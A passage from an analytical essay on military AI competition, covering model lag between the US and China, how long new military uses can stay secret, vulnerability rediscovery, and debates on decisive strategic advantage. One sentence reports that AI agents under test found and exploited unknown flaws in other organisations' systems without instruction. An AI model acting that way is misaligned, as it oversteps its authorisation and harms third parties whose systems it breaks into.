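He then argues that the United States is weaker than it looks on each of these. It has about ten times as many data centres as China and spends five times as much on them, but China generates more than twice as much electricity and is adding capacity fifteen times faster. Forces at the front often cannot connect to a data centre, so they need models that run on a ship or in a vehicle. The US army trains officers in AI and then promotes them less often than their peers, which pushes them towards private companies. China has built institutions to move commercial technology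 into its armed forces.

Critics can reply that computing power and private data do not spread the way ideas do. Computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and so how many ideas it can test at once. On the curve Lohn and Jackson found for large groups of people looking for software flaws, sixteen times as much searching would find about five times as many flaws. The big American companies also learn from paying customers whose work never appears in a research paper. Military data, such as Ukraine's combat images, spread least of all.

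*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. Ukraine has deployed models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly fourteen times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset, is meant for training software to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers. For recognising targets, a well-chosen set of images can matter more than a huge computing cluster, and a rival can collect some of those images without the leader's help.

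Dotterrer's conclusion would hold even if the lag were eight months rather than his figure of three, because the American military often takes years to approve a new system. His argument is weaker for work that needs a lot of computing, such as running thousands of agents to search for new uses. The leader could keep an advantage in that work even if both sides had identical models.

### What four to seven months mean for operations

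The leader's head start begins when its new model is ready, before the rival sees any military use of it. If the leader spends six months finding and fielding a use, a rival six months behind will have a model as good as the one the leader used by the time of the first strike. The head start therefore helps most when the leader can field a use within weeks. Delta's developers could benefit from it, unlike a programme that waits years for approval.

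Suppose the leader needs three months to turn an advantage into a lasting result, as in the earlier worked example. If the rival's models are four to seven months behind, the leader has one to four months to find and field a military use of AI if it wants to finish exploiting it before they catch up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and policy seemed to assume that more is always better. For military purposes, the answer depends partly on how fast the leader's own procurement is. A force that halves its fielding time may gain more than one whose country lengthens its AI lead by a month or two.

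Now suppose the leader does field a use as soon as its model is ready. In the worked example, a rival that detects and designs ten times faster than before answers in 3.3 months, including three months for fielding. If a weaker model makes it only five times faster, it answers in 3.6 months, about nine days later. But if only a model as good as the leader's can find the answer, the rival has to wait for one. With a forward-looking lag of nine months, its answer would arrive after about twelve months, so a leader that reveals one use a year would always have an edge.

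The exact length of the lag therefore matters less than how often a counter needs the best model. The Chrome tests measured copying, because the models were given a flaw and had to build an attack. The strongest American models scored 76 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32, so knowing about a flaw is not always enough to exploit it. Repair looks easier, since coding tools from 2025 repaired about nine in ten of the flaws described to them in *BountyBench*. In Core War, a small model found counters to nearly every human-written program. A rival a few months behind could probably design most software counters to a use it had seen, but not copy the hardest uses.

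A weaker model can also partly compensate by trying more often. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A rival designing a countermeasure on its own computers can fail 21 times at little cost. UK AISI estimated that a long run of the network test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a real break-in, each failure might alert the defender, but the simulation did not penalise alerts.

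This only works when the rival can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is easier with code than with a battle plan. For plans, the rival has to rely more on the model's judgment, so a few months' difference in model quality could matter more than it does in the cyber tests.

The lag also matters more when fielding is quick. If a counter is a software change that takes a week to distribute, a rival with the stronger model responds in just over half a month, while one with the weaker model takes about 50 per cent longer, or nine more days. That delay makes little difference to a campaign that lasts months, but it could decide whether a cyber attack achieves its purpose before the victim fixes the vulnerability.

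### What the Chinese military does with open models

The most detailed public account of the PLA's use of DeepSeek is a Reuters investigation from October 2025, which drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found that the PLA had sought DeepSeek models in a series of tenders that year. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle, the P60, and said it used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks by itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

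In the claim closest to planning, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison is weak because the human team would have only about 17 seconds for each scenario, far too little to plan anything. The system would have spent about five thousandths of a second on each, so it was probably scoring simple variations or running a great many scenarios in parallel. Neither figure measures how good the plans were.

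A tender shows that a unit wanted a system, and a patent shows that someone claimed an idea. A research paper may describe a working prototype, but its results are the developers' own. Reuters could not establish whether all of the products existed. The congressional report from November 2026 has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, but another annex is classified, so outsiders cannot see everything the committee relied on. The committee is arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, so it has a reason to stress the Chinese models' military links.

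The PLA can run DeepSeek or GLM on its own computers, where no American company could see its questions or cut it off. But it has less combat experience to draw on in adapting these models, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its developers would have to take most of their examples from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

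## How long can a new use be kept secret?

A rival whose models are several months behind may still design a counter quickly once it has seen a new use in action. The leader can delay that response only by keeping the use secret until the leader can do the most damage with it. Waiting is risky because the rival may find the same use independently, steal it or notice the preparations.

### Foil that both sides held back

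In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both discovered that aircraft could hide from radar by dropping strips of metal foil cut to half the radar's wavelength. The British called the foil Window and the Germans called it Düppel. British scientists had it ready in the spring of 1942, but the commanders of Britain's night fighters feared that German bombers would copy it at once and blind the radars protecting British cities. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had the same fear and stopped further work on the foil in case the British heard of it. Neither side used the foil for more than a year after both were able to.

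By the summer of 1943 Germany had few bombers left to send against Britain, and the Allies were developing radars that foil affected less. Churchill approved the use of foil, and the bombers that attacked Hamburg on the night of 24 July dropped tons of it. The German defence relied on ground controllers who tracked one bomber and one fighter on radar and steered the fighter to the bomber. The foil filled their screens with false echoes and also blinded the radars on the night fighters and those that aimed the anti-aircraft guns.

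Bomber Command had lost 4.7 per cent of the aircraft it sent against the Ruhr between March and July, and about 6 per cent in earlier raids on Hamburg. The table shows its losses in the weeks after it began to use the foil.

| Night (1943) | Target | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
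| 2–3 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 17–18 August | Peenemünde | 596 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 23–24 August | Berlin | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |

The Germans had clearly recovered within about a month, although the raids aren't strictly comparable, because the bombers met a thunderstorm on 2 August, flew to Peenemünde in bright moonlight and had much farther to go to reach Berlin. German controllers stopped directing each fighter closely from the ground. Single-seat fighters hunted by eye over the target, where searchlights and fires lit up the bombers. The Germans had tried out this method just before the Hamburg raids. Controllers also broadcast the position of the bomber stream so that fighters could join it and find their own targets. Over the winter the fighters received a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the British strips didn't match. In March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of the 795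 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg.

The Hamburg raids killed as many as 41,000 people. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, warned Hitler that similar attacks on six more cities could halt arms production. Bomber Command could not repeat the raids before the German defence recovered, so its advantage did not last long enough to achieve the result its commander wanted.

The Germans did copy the idea, as the British had feared, and dropped foil over England that October, but by then they had too few aircraft to do much harm. The delay also increased British losses. In the Ruhr campaign Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft on about 18,500 flights. At the 2.8 per cent loss rate of the four Hamburg raids, it would have lost about 350 fewer. That figure is too high, since the Germans would have adapted during the campaign, but even a third of it would have been more than 100 bombers. Göring's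 ban was probably the worse mistake, because it also discouraged his engineers from preparing their radars for British use of the same idea.

### A rule for spending a secret

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) treats the choice of when to use a secret advantage as a formal problem. Double agents, cracked codes and new weapons can all surprise an enemy, but using them risks revealing them. Axelrod advised setting a threshold and acting only when an event is important enough to reach it. He illustrated this with a die game in which waiting costs money. On average, a player who acts on the first roll earns $7, one who waits for a three or higher earns $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

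Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to secret ways into an opponent's computers. Their model has four quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes, but only the odds of future ones.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it.
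- The discount, w, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.

Let V be the value of holding a working resource. If the owner uses it now, it gains s and has a chance S of keeping something worth V, which is worth wSV today. If the owner waits, it gains nothing now and has wPV. Using the resource is therefore better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, or:

s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner expects to give up by acting. V itself depends on how often the owner acts. If the owner acts in a share q of years and gains G on average each time, then:

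V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.95 and S = 0.5. An owner that acts on a 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time. V is then 3 divided by 0.415, or about 7.2, and no other threshold gives a higher value. The rule gives the same result: w(P − S)V is 0.9 × 0.45 × 7.2, or about 2.9, so a 3 is just high enough to act on.

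The next table lowers P to represent AI that might help rivals find the same use independently, and lowers S to represent AI that might help them detect and counter a use they have seen. The last column replaces the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because a few events in international politics matter far more than the rest.

| Case | P | S | Use on a roll of | V | With doubling stakes, use at |
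|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.5 | 3 or more | 7.2 | 16 or more |
| More rediscovery | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 or more | 6.4 | 2 or more |
| Faster detection and countering | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 or more | 5.2 | 16 or more |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 or more | 4.4 | 8 or more |

AI therefore gives the owner of a secret reasons both to use it sooner and to hold it back. Rivals are more likely to rediscover the secret while the owner waits, which favours using it at once. But they also counter it faster once it is used, which favours saving it for something important. With these numbers, the net effect is somewhat earlier use, and the secret loses nearly 40 per cent of its value. With different numbers, the owner might do better to wait.

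The second row overstates the secret's value to its owner because it leaves S at 0.5 while P falls. A rival that might find an unused secret might equally find one that its owner has used without being noticed. If S falls in proportion to P, to about 0.32, the owner should wait for a 2 or more, and V drops to about 5.0. Rediscovery still leads the owner to use the secret sooner, but by less than the second row suggests.

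Axelrod and Iliev test the model against real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws, and a repair to any of them might have disabled it, so they infer that its persistence was low. Its designers had also hidden it well enough to escape notice for 17 months. Under the model, such a weapon should be used early, and it was. But the case is a weak test, because the stakes were so high that almost any rule would have favored early use.

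They also argue that China acted too early in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports and could have kept that hold for years. Japan, the United States and others responded by investing in other sources, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China could not use the same threat again. But when China restricted these exports again in 2025, car makers in several countries had to stop production lines. The threat worked much better the second time than Axelrod and Iliev expected, which shows how hard it is to estimate S even for something everyone can see.

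The basic formula also leaves out K, the harm the owner expects from the rival's copy. In 1942 Britain held back its foil less because it feared losing the advantage than because it feared Germany would use foil against it. With K included, the owner should act only when s is greater than w(P − S)V + K. Britain's K fell as the German bomber force shrank, and by July 1943 the stakes exceeded the total. For a military with many expensive targets, K could be the larger term.

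### How often do two searchers find the same thing?

No one has counted how often two armies independently find the same tactic. The nearest evidence is for software flaws, because companies record who reported each one. Those records give some idea of P.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of attacks on flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that other people found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year, and under 1 per cent within 90 days. On average, an attack remained usable for 6.9 years. If rediscovery were the only risk, P would be about 0.94. The average life of 6.9 years suggests a P closer to 0.86, presumably because programmers also remove flaws by accident when they rewrite code.

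Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the study could count only discoveries that became public (The Intercept, 2017). A government that holds a secret flaw mostly worries that another government or a criminal group has found it and is also keeping it secret. The real rate of rediscovery must therefore be higher than 5.7 per cent, but nobody can measure by how much.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different records and found a higher figure. Of more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers, at least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent. The share was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the browsers because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated.

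These percentages aren't yearly rates, so they can't be compared directly with RAND's. They also concern flaws that many people were hunting for at the same time to earn rewards. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which suggests that people often search the same place at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed in the OpenSSL encryption software for about three years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

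Since AI tools became common, maintainers have said they receive many more duplicate reports of the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list discussion from April and May 2026, Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before anyone had published them. Greg KH (2026), the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, said that duplicates reached the Linux kernel team within the few days it took to accept a repair. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of the genuine security flaws reported to his project were reported more than once. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* says that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from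 people who used the same tools.

These are impressions from busy people, and the worst-affected projects are the most likely to complain. But the impressions are consistent with one another, and the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger support them. Samba's rate of one third is well above that of any program in the 2017 data.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured the wider effect in public records in *SoK*, a preprint led by researchers at the US standards agency NIST. They counted 2.3 times as many published flaws in 2026 as in 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Governments that store secret flaws rely on old code staying unexamined, so this trend puts those flaws at risk of discovery.

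If the yearly risk of rediscovery rose by the same factor, RAND's 5.7 per cent would become 30 to 48 per cent, and P would fall to between 0.70 and 0.52, a range that includes the 0.6 in the worked example. This calculation is rough. AI may not explain the whole rise, because only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, although many people who use AI tools probably don't say so. A government's stored flaws may also be harder to find than the ones people report.

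### Do different models suggest the same ideas?

If every capable model gave the same answers, a leader could not expect a use that its AI suggested to stay secret for long. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, argued that people should assume that models do give the same answers and treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Lang offered the duplicate reports as further evidence for that view. Experiments suggest that Bachmeyer is right about only some flaws.

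*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small or cheap models could find 95 published flaws that an AI system had already found in eight software projects. AISLE, the company that produced the benchmark, sells that system. The models received the right files but no description of the flaws. A separate model marked an answer correct only if it identified the same code, cause, method of attack and effect as the published flaw.

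With four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95 and the worst found 38. When the models were given a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Flaws in web applications were much easier to find than flaws in C, an older language used for most operating systems and encryption software. The typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript and 31 per cent of those in C.

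Results also varied between attempts by the same model. In 62 per cent of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw in at least one of its four attempts. The four best models, with one attempt each, together found about 68 flaws, slightly more than the best model found in four attempts. A rival will therefore rediscover more flaws by running several different models many times than by running one model once.

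David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got nearly the opposite result with harder flaws. They chose six flaws in operating systems and video software that public evidence links to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and again gave the models the right files. Three models made 54 attempts in total and found the intended flaw in six, with GPT-5.5 responsible for five of those. In four of the six tasks, no model found the intended flaw. The models usually settled on other suspicious code in the same file.

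This experiment probably understates what a determined rival could do. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes, and one of the other two models dates from July 2025. The paper calls the third Claude Opus 4.7 but gives the technical name of a model from May 2025. *HoF-Bench* probably overstates the danger, because it uses flaws that AISLE's own tools could find, and the company has an interest in showing that cheap models are enough. Both experiments also told the models which files to read, but a rival searching for a secret would have to work that out.

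*CyberGym* (2025) reports that, in a test without that help, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws in a large set of open-source projects and GPT-5 found 22, including four that GPT-4.1 also found. Only three flaws were therefore unique to the older model, while 18 were unique to the newer one. If both models had drawn at random from one pool of flaws, an overlap of four would imply a pool of only about 38. The true pool must be larger, because both models will tend to find the easy flaws first.

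The evidence suggests that obvious discoveries will not stay secret, because many models will suggest them to anyone who asks, while obscure ones will stay secret until rivals have better models. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models took about 10 months to match the first AI system that could find real software flaws unaided with mostly correct results, and about 14 months to match the first with an expert's accuracy. Those delays are longer than most of the lags in test scores, perhaps because using a model well on real software takes more than a high score.

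Before a leader relies on a secret use, it can test whether AI would suggest that use to rivals. It can run the best open-weight models on its own computers and give them the problem that the use solves, many times and in different words. If they suggest the use, the leader should assume that its rivals know it. If they don't, the leader has some reason for confidence, though a rival might ask a better question.

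Rivals should be less likely to discover the same military use independently than researchers are to find the same software flaw. Two people who examine a program see the same code, while a rival has to guess at the leader's equipment, stocks and training. Uses built from commercial parts are an exception, because the capabilities of products such as cheap drones are widely known. In the Core War experiments, separate searches produced programs that came to behave in similar ways, which suggests that searchers who start far apart can still reach similar good solutions to the same problem.

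### What else gives a secret away?

A rival can also learn of a new use by watching for preparations. AI makes this easier because a model can compare every new satellite image of a training area with the last one and read every tender, job advertisement and online post by a soldier. It may also notice hints of untried methods, like those that American attachés overlooked before 1941.

However, Axelrod argued in 1979 that the potential for surprise and deception may increase as observation technology improves. A plausible reason is that people trust a good source, so an enemy who learns to feed it false information can mislead them more completely. Axelrod also expected leaders to be most overconfident about an opponent's behaviour when the stakes are large. An opponent who follows the threshold rule behaves predictably for years, then deceives when the stakes are high enough.

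Theft can expose many secrets at once. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the most important flaw a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable unpatched computers in about 150 countries. Herr and colleagues note that other attackers had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against reading much into such a small and unrepresentative sample.

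AI should make such thefts more common, since thieves can use the same systems that software makers use to find flaws. It also gives them more to steal, because a force that uses a model to search for new uses will have records of its questions, the model's answers and the ideas that passed its tests, probably on a few servers. A thief who copies those records gets all of it, including ideas the force hasn't yet fielded.

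An AI system searching for new uses can also reveal one by trying it. Lbath and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems without being instructed to. Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar events with their models. An agent that tested a military idea on a real network in this way would reveal it to the defender before any commander had decided to use it.

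However, AI reduces the number of people who need to know a secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a one in 2,000 chance of giving it away in a year. With 500 people, the secret has a 78 per cent chance of lasting the year. If a model did most of the analysis and only 50 people knew, the chance would be 97.5 per cent. The benefit is greatest during the search for new uses, because staff officers and engineers who would once have known about an idea may never hear of it.

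A new use can be kept secret for less time when soldiers have to train for it. The two German deserters of 1915 knew about the gas because they belonged to units waiting to attack with it. A use that needs new drills or equipment will still involve thousands of people for weeks or months, but one delivered as a software update on the morning of the attack may not. AI should therefore help most to hide uses that commanders can hold back until the last moment.

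The leader also has no sure way to know whether a secret has survived, because a rival that discovers it has good reason to hide the discovery. In the earlier example, a leader finds twenty uses and holds them all back for one large attack. With P at 0.95, it can expect 19 to still be secret after a year. With P at 0.6, it can expect 12 after one year and about 7 after two, and it won't know which ones. It could then launch the attack when its rival has already prepared defences against a third or more of the uses. A single theft could also expose all twenty at once.

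### When do states reveal a capability?

If a state hides its best weapons, they cannot deter rivals, who will underestimate the state and may start a fight they would otherwise have avoided. Revealing the weapons lets rivals start work on countermeasures. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article by Green and Long in *International Security*, argues that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

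Both conditions fit the threshold rule. A state that can get the same effect another way loses little when one method stops working, and a capability that rivals can't counter has a high S. In either case, the state loses less by using or showing the capability, so a smaller political gain is enough to justify doing so. The rule was written for attacks, but a demonstration reveals a secret in much the same way.

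A state can keep a large secret for years. The American F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and its crews trained at night from a remote base in Nevada until the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988. In *Selective Disclosure*, Thomas Mahnken argues that governments should choose deliberately what to reveal, how and when. His cases include the F-117, two American bombers and the Homing Overlay Experiment, a missile-defence programme that intercepted a dummy warhead in 1984. A demonstration can also mislead. Congressional auditors later found that the army had planned to fake a success in early Homing Overlay tests, though it dropped the plan before the successful test.

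Revealing a capability may also help others to build it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, discusses this risk, which Britain also weighed with its foil. The risk is greater for ideas than for aircraft. The Soviet Union could not build an F-117 from a photograph, but a rival can often repeat a tactic after a short description.

AI could make states more willing to reveal new uses. If a leader's models keep producing them, each one is easier to replace, so the leader can reveal one as proof that it has others. And if a rival will probably find a use within two years, revealing it now as a warning does more for the leader than keeping it secret until then. But faster countermeasures make states less willing to reveal uses, because the leader can no longer doubt that the rival will respond.

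A demonstration also shows a rival where to look, even if it hides the details. In *HoF-Bench*, cheap models found up to two-thirds of the flaws once they had the right files. A government that shows a new use of drones against ships gives every rival's models a similar hint, and may expose related uses it meant to keep secret.

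## Can the faster side win if each of its advantages is brief?

A leader that cannot keep its discoveries secret for long might still win if it introduces each new one before its rival has recovered from the last. Its lasting edge would come from its greater speed rather than from any single weapon or tactic. Several defence analysts now treat that speed as the main source of military power. Writers on advanced AI have argued for years over a larger version of this question, how long a technological lead must be before one actor can dominate the rest.

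### Speed of adaptation as the advantage

Clark and colleagues describe a loop with three steps. A force collects data from its encounters with the enemy and from intelligence on enemy equipment. Engineers use the data to revise tactics, software and settings. The force then sends the tested changes to its units before the enemy can react. They claim that a force that repeats this loop faster than its enemy can decisively defeat it, even if the enemy has better equipment and more firepower. They think the first military to build the means to do this may gain an advantage that nobody can overcome.

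They mean how quickly a force can change between fights. A clever decision in battle helps the unit that made it, but the enemy may cancel its effect the next day. An organisation that can change its whole force every few weeks keeps that ability even after the enemy has countered each change. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, goes further and predicts that a force that can revise its tactics overnight will crush one that depends on a procurement cycle of several years.

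The best example in the Hudson report is the Black Sea. Small Ukrainian teams kept changing the hulls, explosive loads and steering of their sea drones, using data that each drone sent back. They kept Russia's fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended harbours. The drones were only part of the cause, since Ukraine also hit the fleet with missiles, but Russia never found a countermeasure that restored its control of the western Black Sea.

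The war on land fits the claim less well. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a From the Crow's Nest podcast interview about the report, Clark attributes the stalemate partly to Russia having learned to adapt too. He adds that widely shared technology makes it hard for anyone to achieve decisive results. After American forces had struck thousands of targets in Iran over several weeks, Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz. Clark thinks a war over Taiwan could also become long and inconclusive.

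That is more cautious than the report's summary, and the two are consistent only if the difference in speed is large. A force that adapts quickly may well defeat one that hardly adapts. Once both sides have learned to adapt quickly, the faster one may gain little, and a rival can learn by copying, as Russia has. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), an electronic warfare magazine's write-up of the interview, reports that Clark attributes Ukraine's survival to speed of adaptation alone. This explanation omits Western weapons and money, as well as Russia's poor planning in 2022.

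AI would have to speed up the whole loop to make much difference. Clark told the podcast that if a force generates ideas faster but cannot test them faster, the ideas have to wait for a test range. He wants the Pentagon to do more testing in simulation and to collect measurements from units already in the field. The US Army War College's article on military AI describes the opposite risk, that a force adapting in an emergency may field unvalidated systems.

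Clark also thinks a military has to interact with an opponent to learn which of its own changes trouble that opponent. It can learn some of this in peacetime. He gives the example of China, whose pressure on its neighbours stops short of war but shows it how they and the United States respond.

The side under attack may even learn more than the attacker. One argument, borrowed from evolutionary biology, is that a stronger force puts its enemy under heavier pressure, so the enemy's failed methods disappear quickly and its successful ones spread. The weaker side's fighters also tend to be more varied and to spend years on the same ground. If this is right, a leading side that keeps attacking in new ways also trains its opponent to respond.

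Simulations cannot yet settle whether the faster side can win if each of its advantages is brief. *Beyond the Battlefield* models Russian attackers, Ukrainian repair crews, and the power stations and data centres they fight over. In the model, the side that adapts faster keeps an advantage for long periods. But the researchers chose the odds that an attack or repair succeeds, so the result mostly reflects those odds.

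### How long a lead would be enough?

The debate about leads in AI starts from a forecast by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that no one would get far ahead, because progress would be spread among many companies and countries that trade with and steal from one another.

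Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast but disputed the conclusion. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead had before, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

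Kokotajlo also argued that a project can get so far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it keeps to itself. The project with the most private discoveries can therefore use more discoveries than any other, even if it makes only a small share of the total. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at more than 30 per cent.

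The thirty-year comparison is open to dispute. Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have found too little fuel and steel to keep its tanks moving. Kokotajlo thought it could have conquered western Europe before running out, or converted the economy within a year or two. In 2001 the United States had a lead of about that size in Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. It won the early battles easily but failed politically.

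A few months later, Kokotajlo found what he considered a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each car's speed increases by three metres per second every second, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second starts. Seven seconds later it is 76.5 metres ahead, but the second is still three seconds behind.

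That happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. In reality a leader would get most of its ideas from public research, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind pushing both cars. Suppose both are travelling at 10 metres per second and the first is 30 metres ahead, a lead of three seconds. The wind pushes both up to 100 metres per second, and the first car's own engine widens the gap to 60 metres. The first car is now twice as far ahead, but its lead has shrunk to 0.6 seconds.

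The same arithmetic works for ideas. If a year of progress at the old pace is worth 100 ideas, a thirty-year lead is worth 3,000. The leader starts one year ahead, with 100 private ideas. Progress then speeds up for three years, and the leader keeps its own discoveries private. The table assumes that nothing leaks and that the rival has only the public ideas.

| Pace of progress | Leader's share of new ideas | Private ideas after three years | Time the rival needs to make up the gap | At least 3,000? |
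|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 10% | 400 | 5 months | No |
| 10 times faster | 30% | 1,000 | 17 months | No |
| 100 times faster | 10% | 3,100 | 4 months | Barely |
| 100 times faster | 30% | 9,100 | 16 months | Yes |

If progress is ten times faster and a tenth of the new ideas are the leader's own, its private store of ideas quadruples while its lead in time falls from a year to five months. The store is still far below the threshold, which is the equivalent of thirty years of progress. If progress is a hundred times faster, the lead falls to four months, but the store just reaches the threshold. A short lead can therefore still be decisive if progress is fast enough, though the leader has to build most of it during the acceleration, since the year's lead it started with contributes almost nothing.

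This assumes that power depends on how many ideas a side has that its rival lacks. When someone suggested this to Kokotajlo, he agreed it might be better than his own approach, which relied on time. Neither approach accounts for the months a country needs to turn ideas into weapons, and that delay matters more as the lead gets shorter.

### Companies, states and leaks

Christiano objected that a company that kept its discoveries private would fall behind competitors that sold theirs and spent the income on more research and computing power. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. But he agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

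Kokotajlo also thought a decisive advantage was much more likely if a government became involved. A government can tax an economy that is growing because of public AI research and spend the money on a secret project that sells nothing. Militaries rarely sell their best methods, so Christiano's objection applies less to operational uses than to commercial AI. A company might also keep its methods secret by selling only its models' answers.

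Most of the remaining disagreement is over leaks. Kokotajlo argued that technology could move 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and spying became only slightly more common, because the people and institutions would be much the same. A spy would still need years to rise through an organisation. At ten times the old pace, a project that lost all its secrets once every two years would make more progress between leaks, but each leak would give away about 2,000 private ideas instead of 200.

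After finding his mistake, Kokotajlo was unsure whether slow leaks would make up for the shrinking time lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past accelerations. A rival also needs time to understand what it has stolen, which favours the leader when the lead is only a few months. But AI might shorten that step too, since a model can read and test stolen code.

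### Could a lead of months decide a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case that a short lead could be decisive in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. The country that gets there first would then use those systems to develop weapons. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons decades ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He argues that a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, could give one side a similar superiority.

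The argument depends on AI research accelerating so much that a lead of a few months means a large difference in ability, and on the leader turning that ability into usable force before rivals catch up. Rivals' models are now roughly six to eight months behind. If Kokotajlo's correction is right, that lag would shrink as progress sped up, unless the leader's private discoveries supplied much of the acceleration. Aschenbrenner himself warned that AI companies protected their secrets so poorly that China could steal the most important ones.

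Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. A rival that steals the leading model starts almost level with the leader. A rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centres before the lead becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes nuclear instability and other catastrophes more likely, and that cooperation would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

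Sabotage is a bigger problem for short leads. An attack that stops the leader's work for two months removes a third of a six-month lead but only a fifteenth of a thirty-month lead. If a few months could decide the outcome, the rival would also have to act early, perhaps before it was sure of the leader's progress. A leader that announces that its lead will be decisive therefore gives the rival more reason to attack.

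### What traders gain by being slightly faster

Traders in financial markets compete for very brief advantages, which researchers have measured. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two products that follow the same index of large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the other follows a moment later. Before it does, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one, sell the other and keep the difference.

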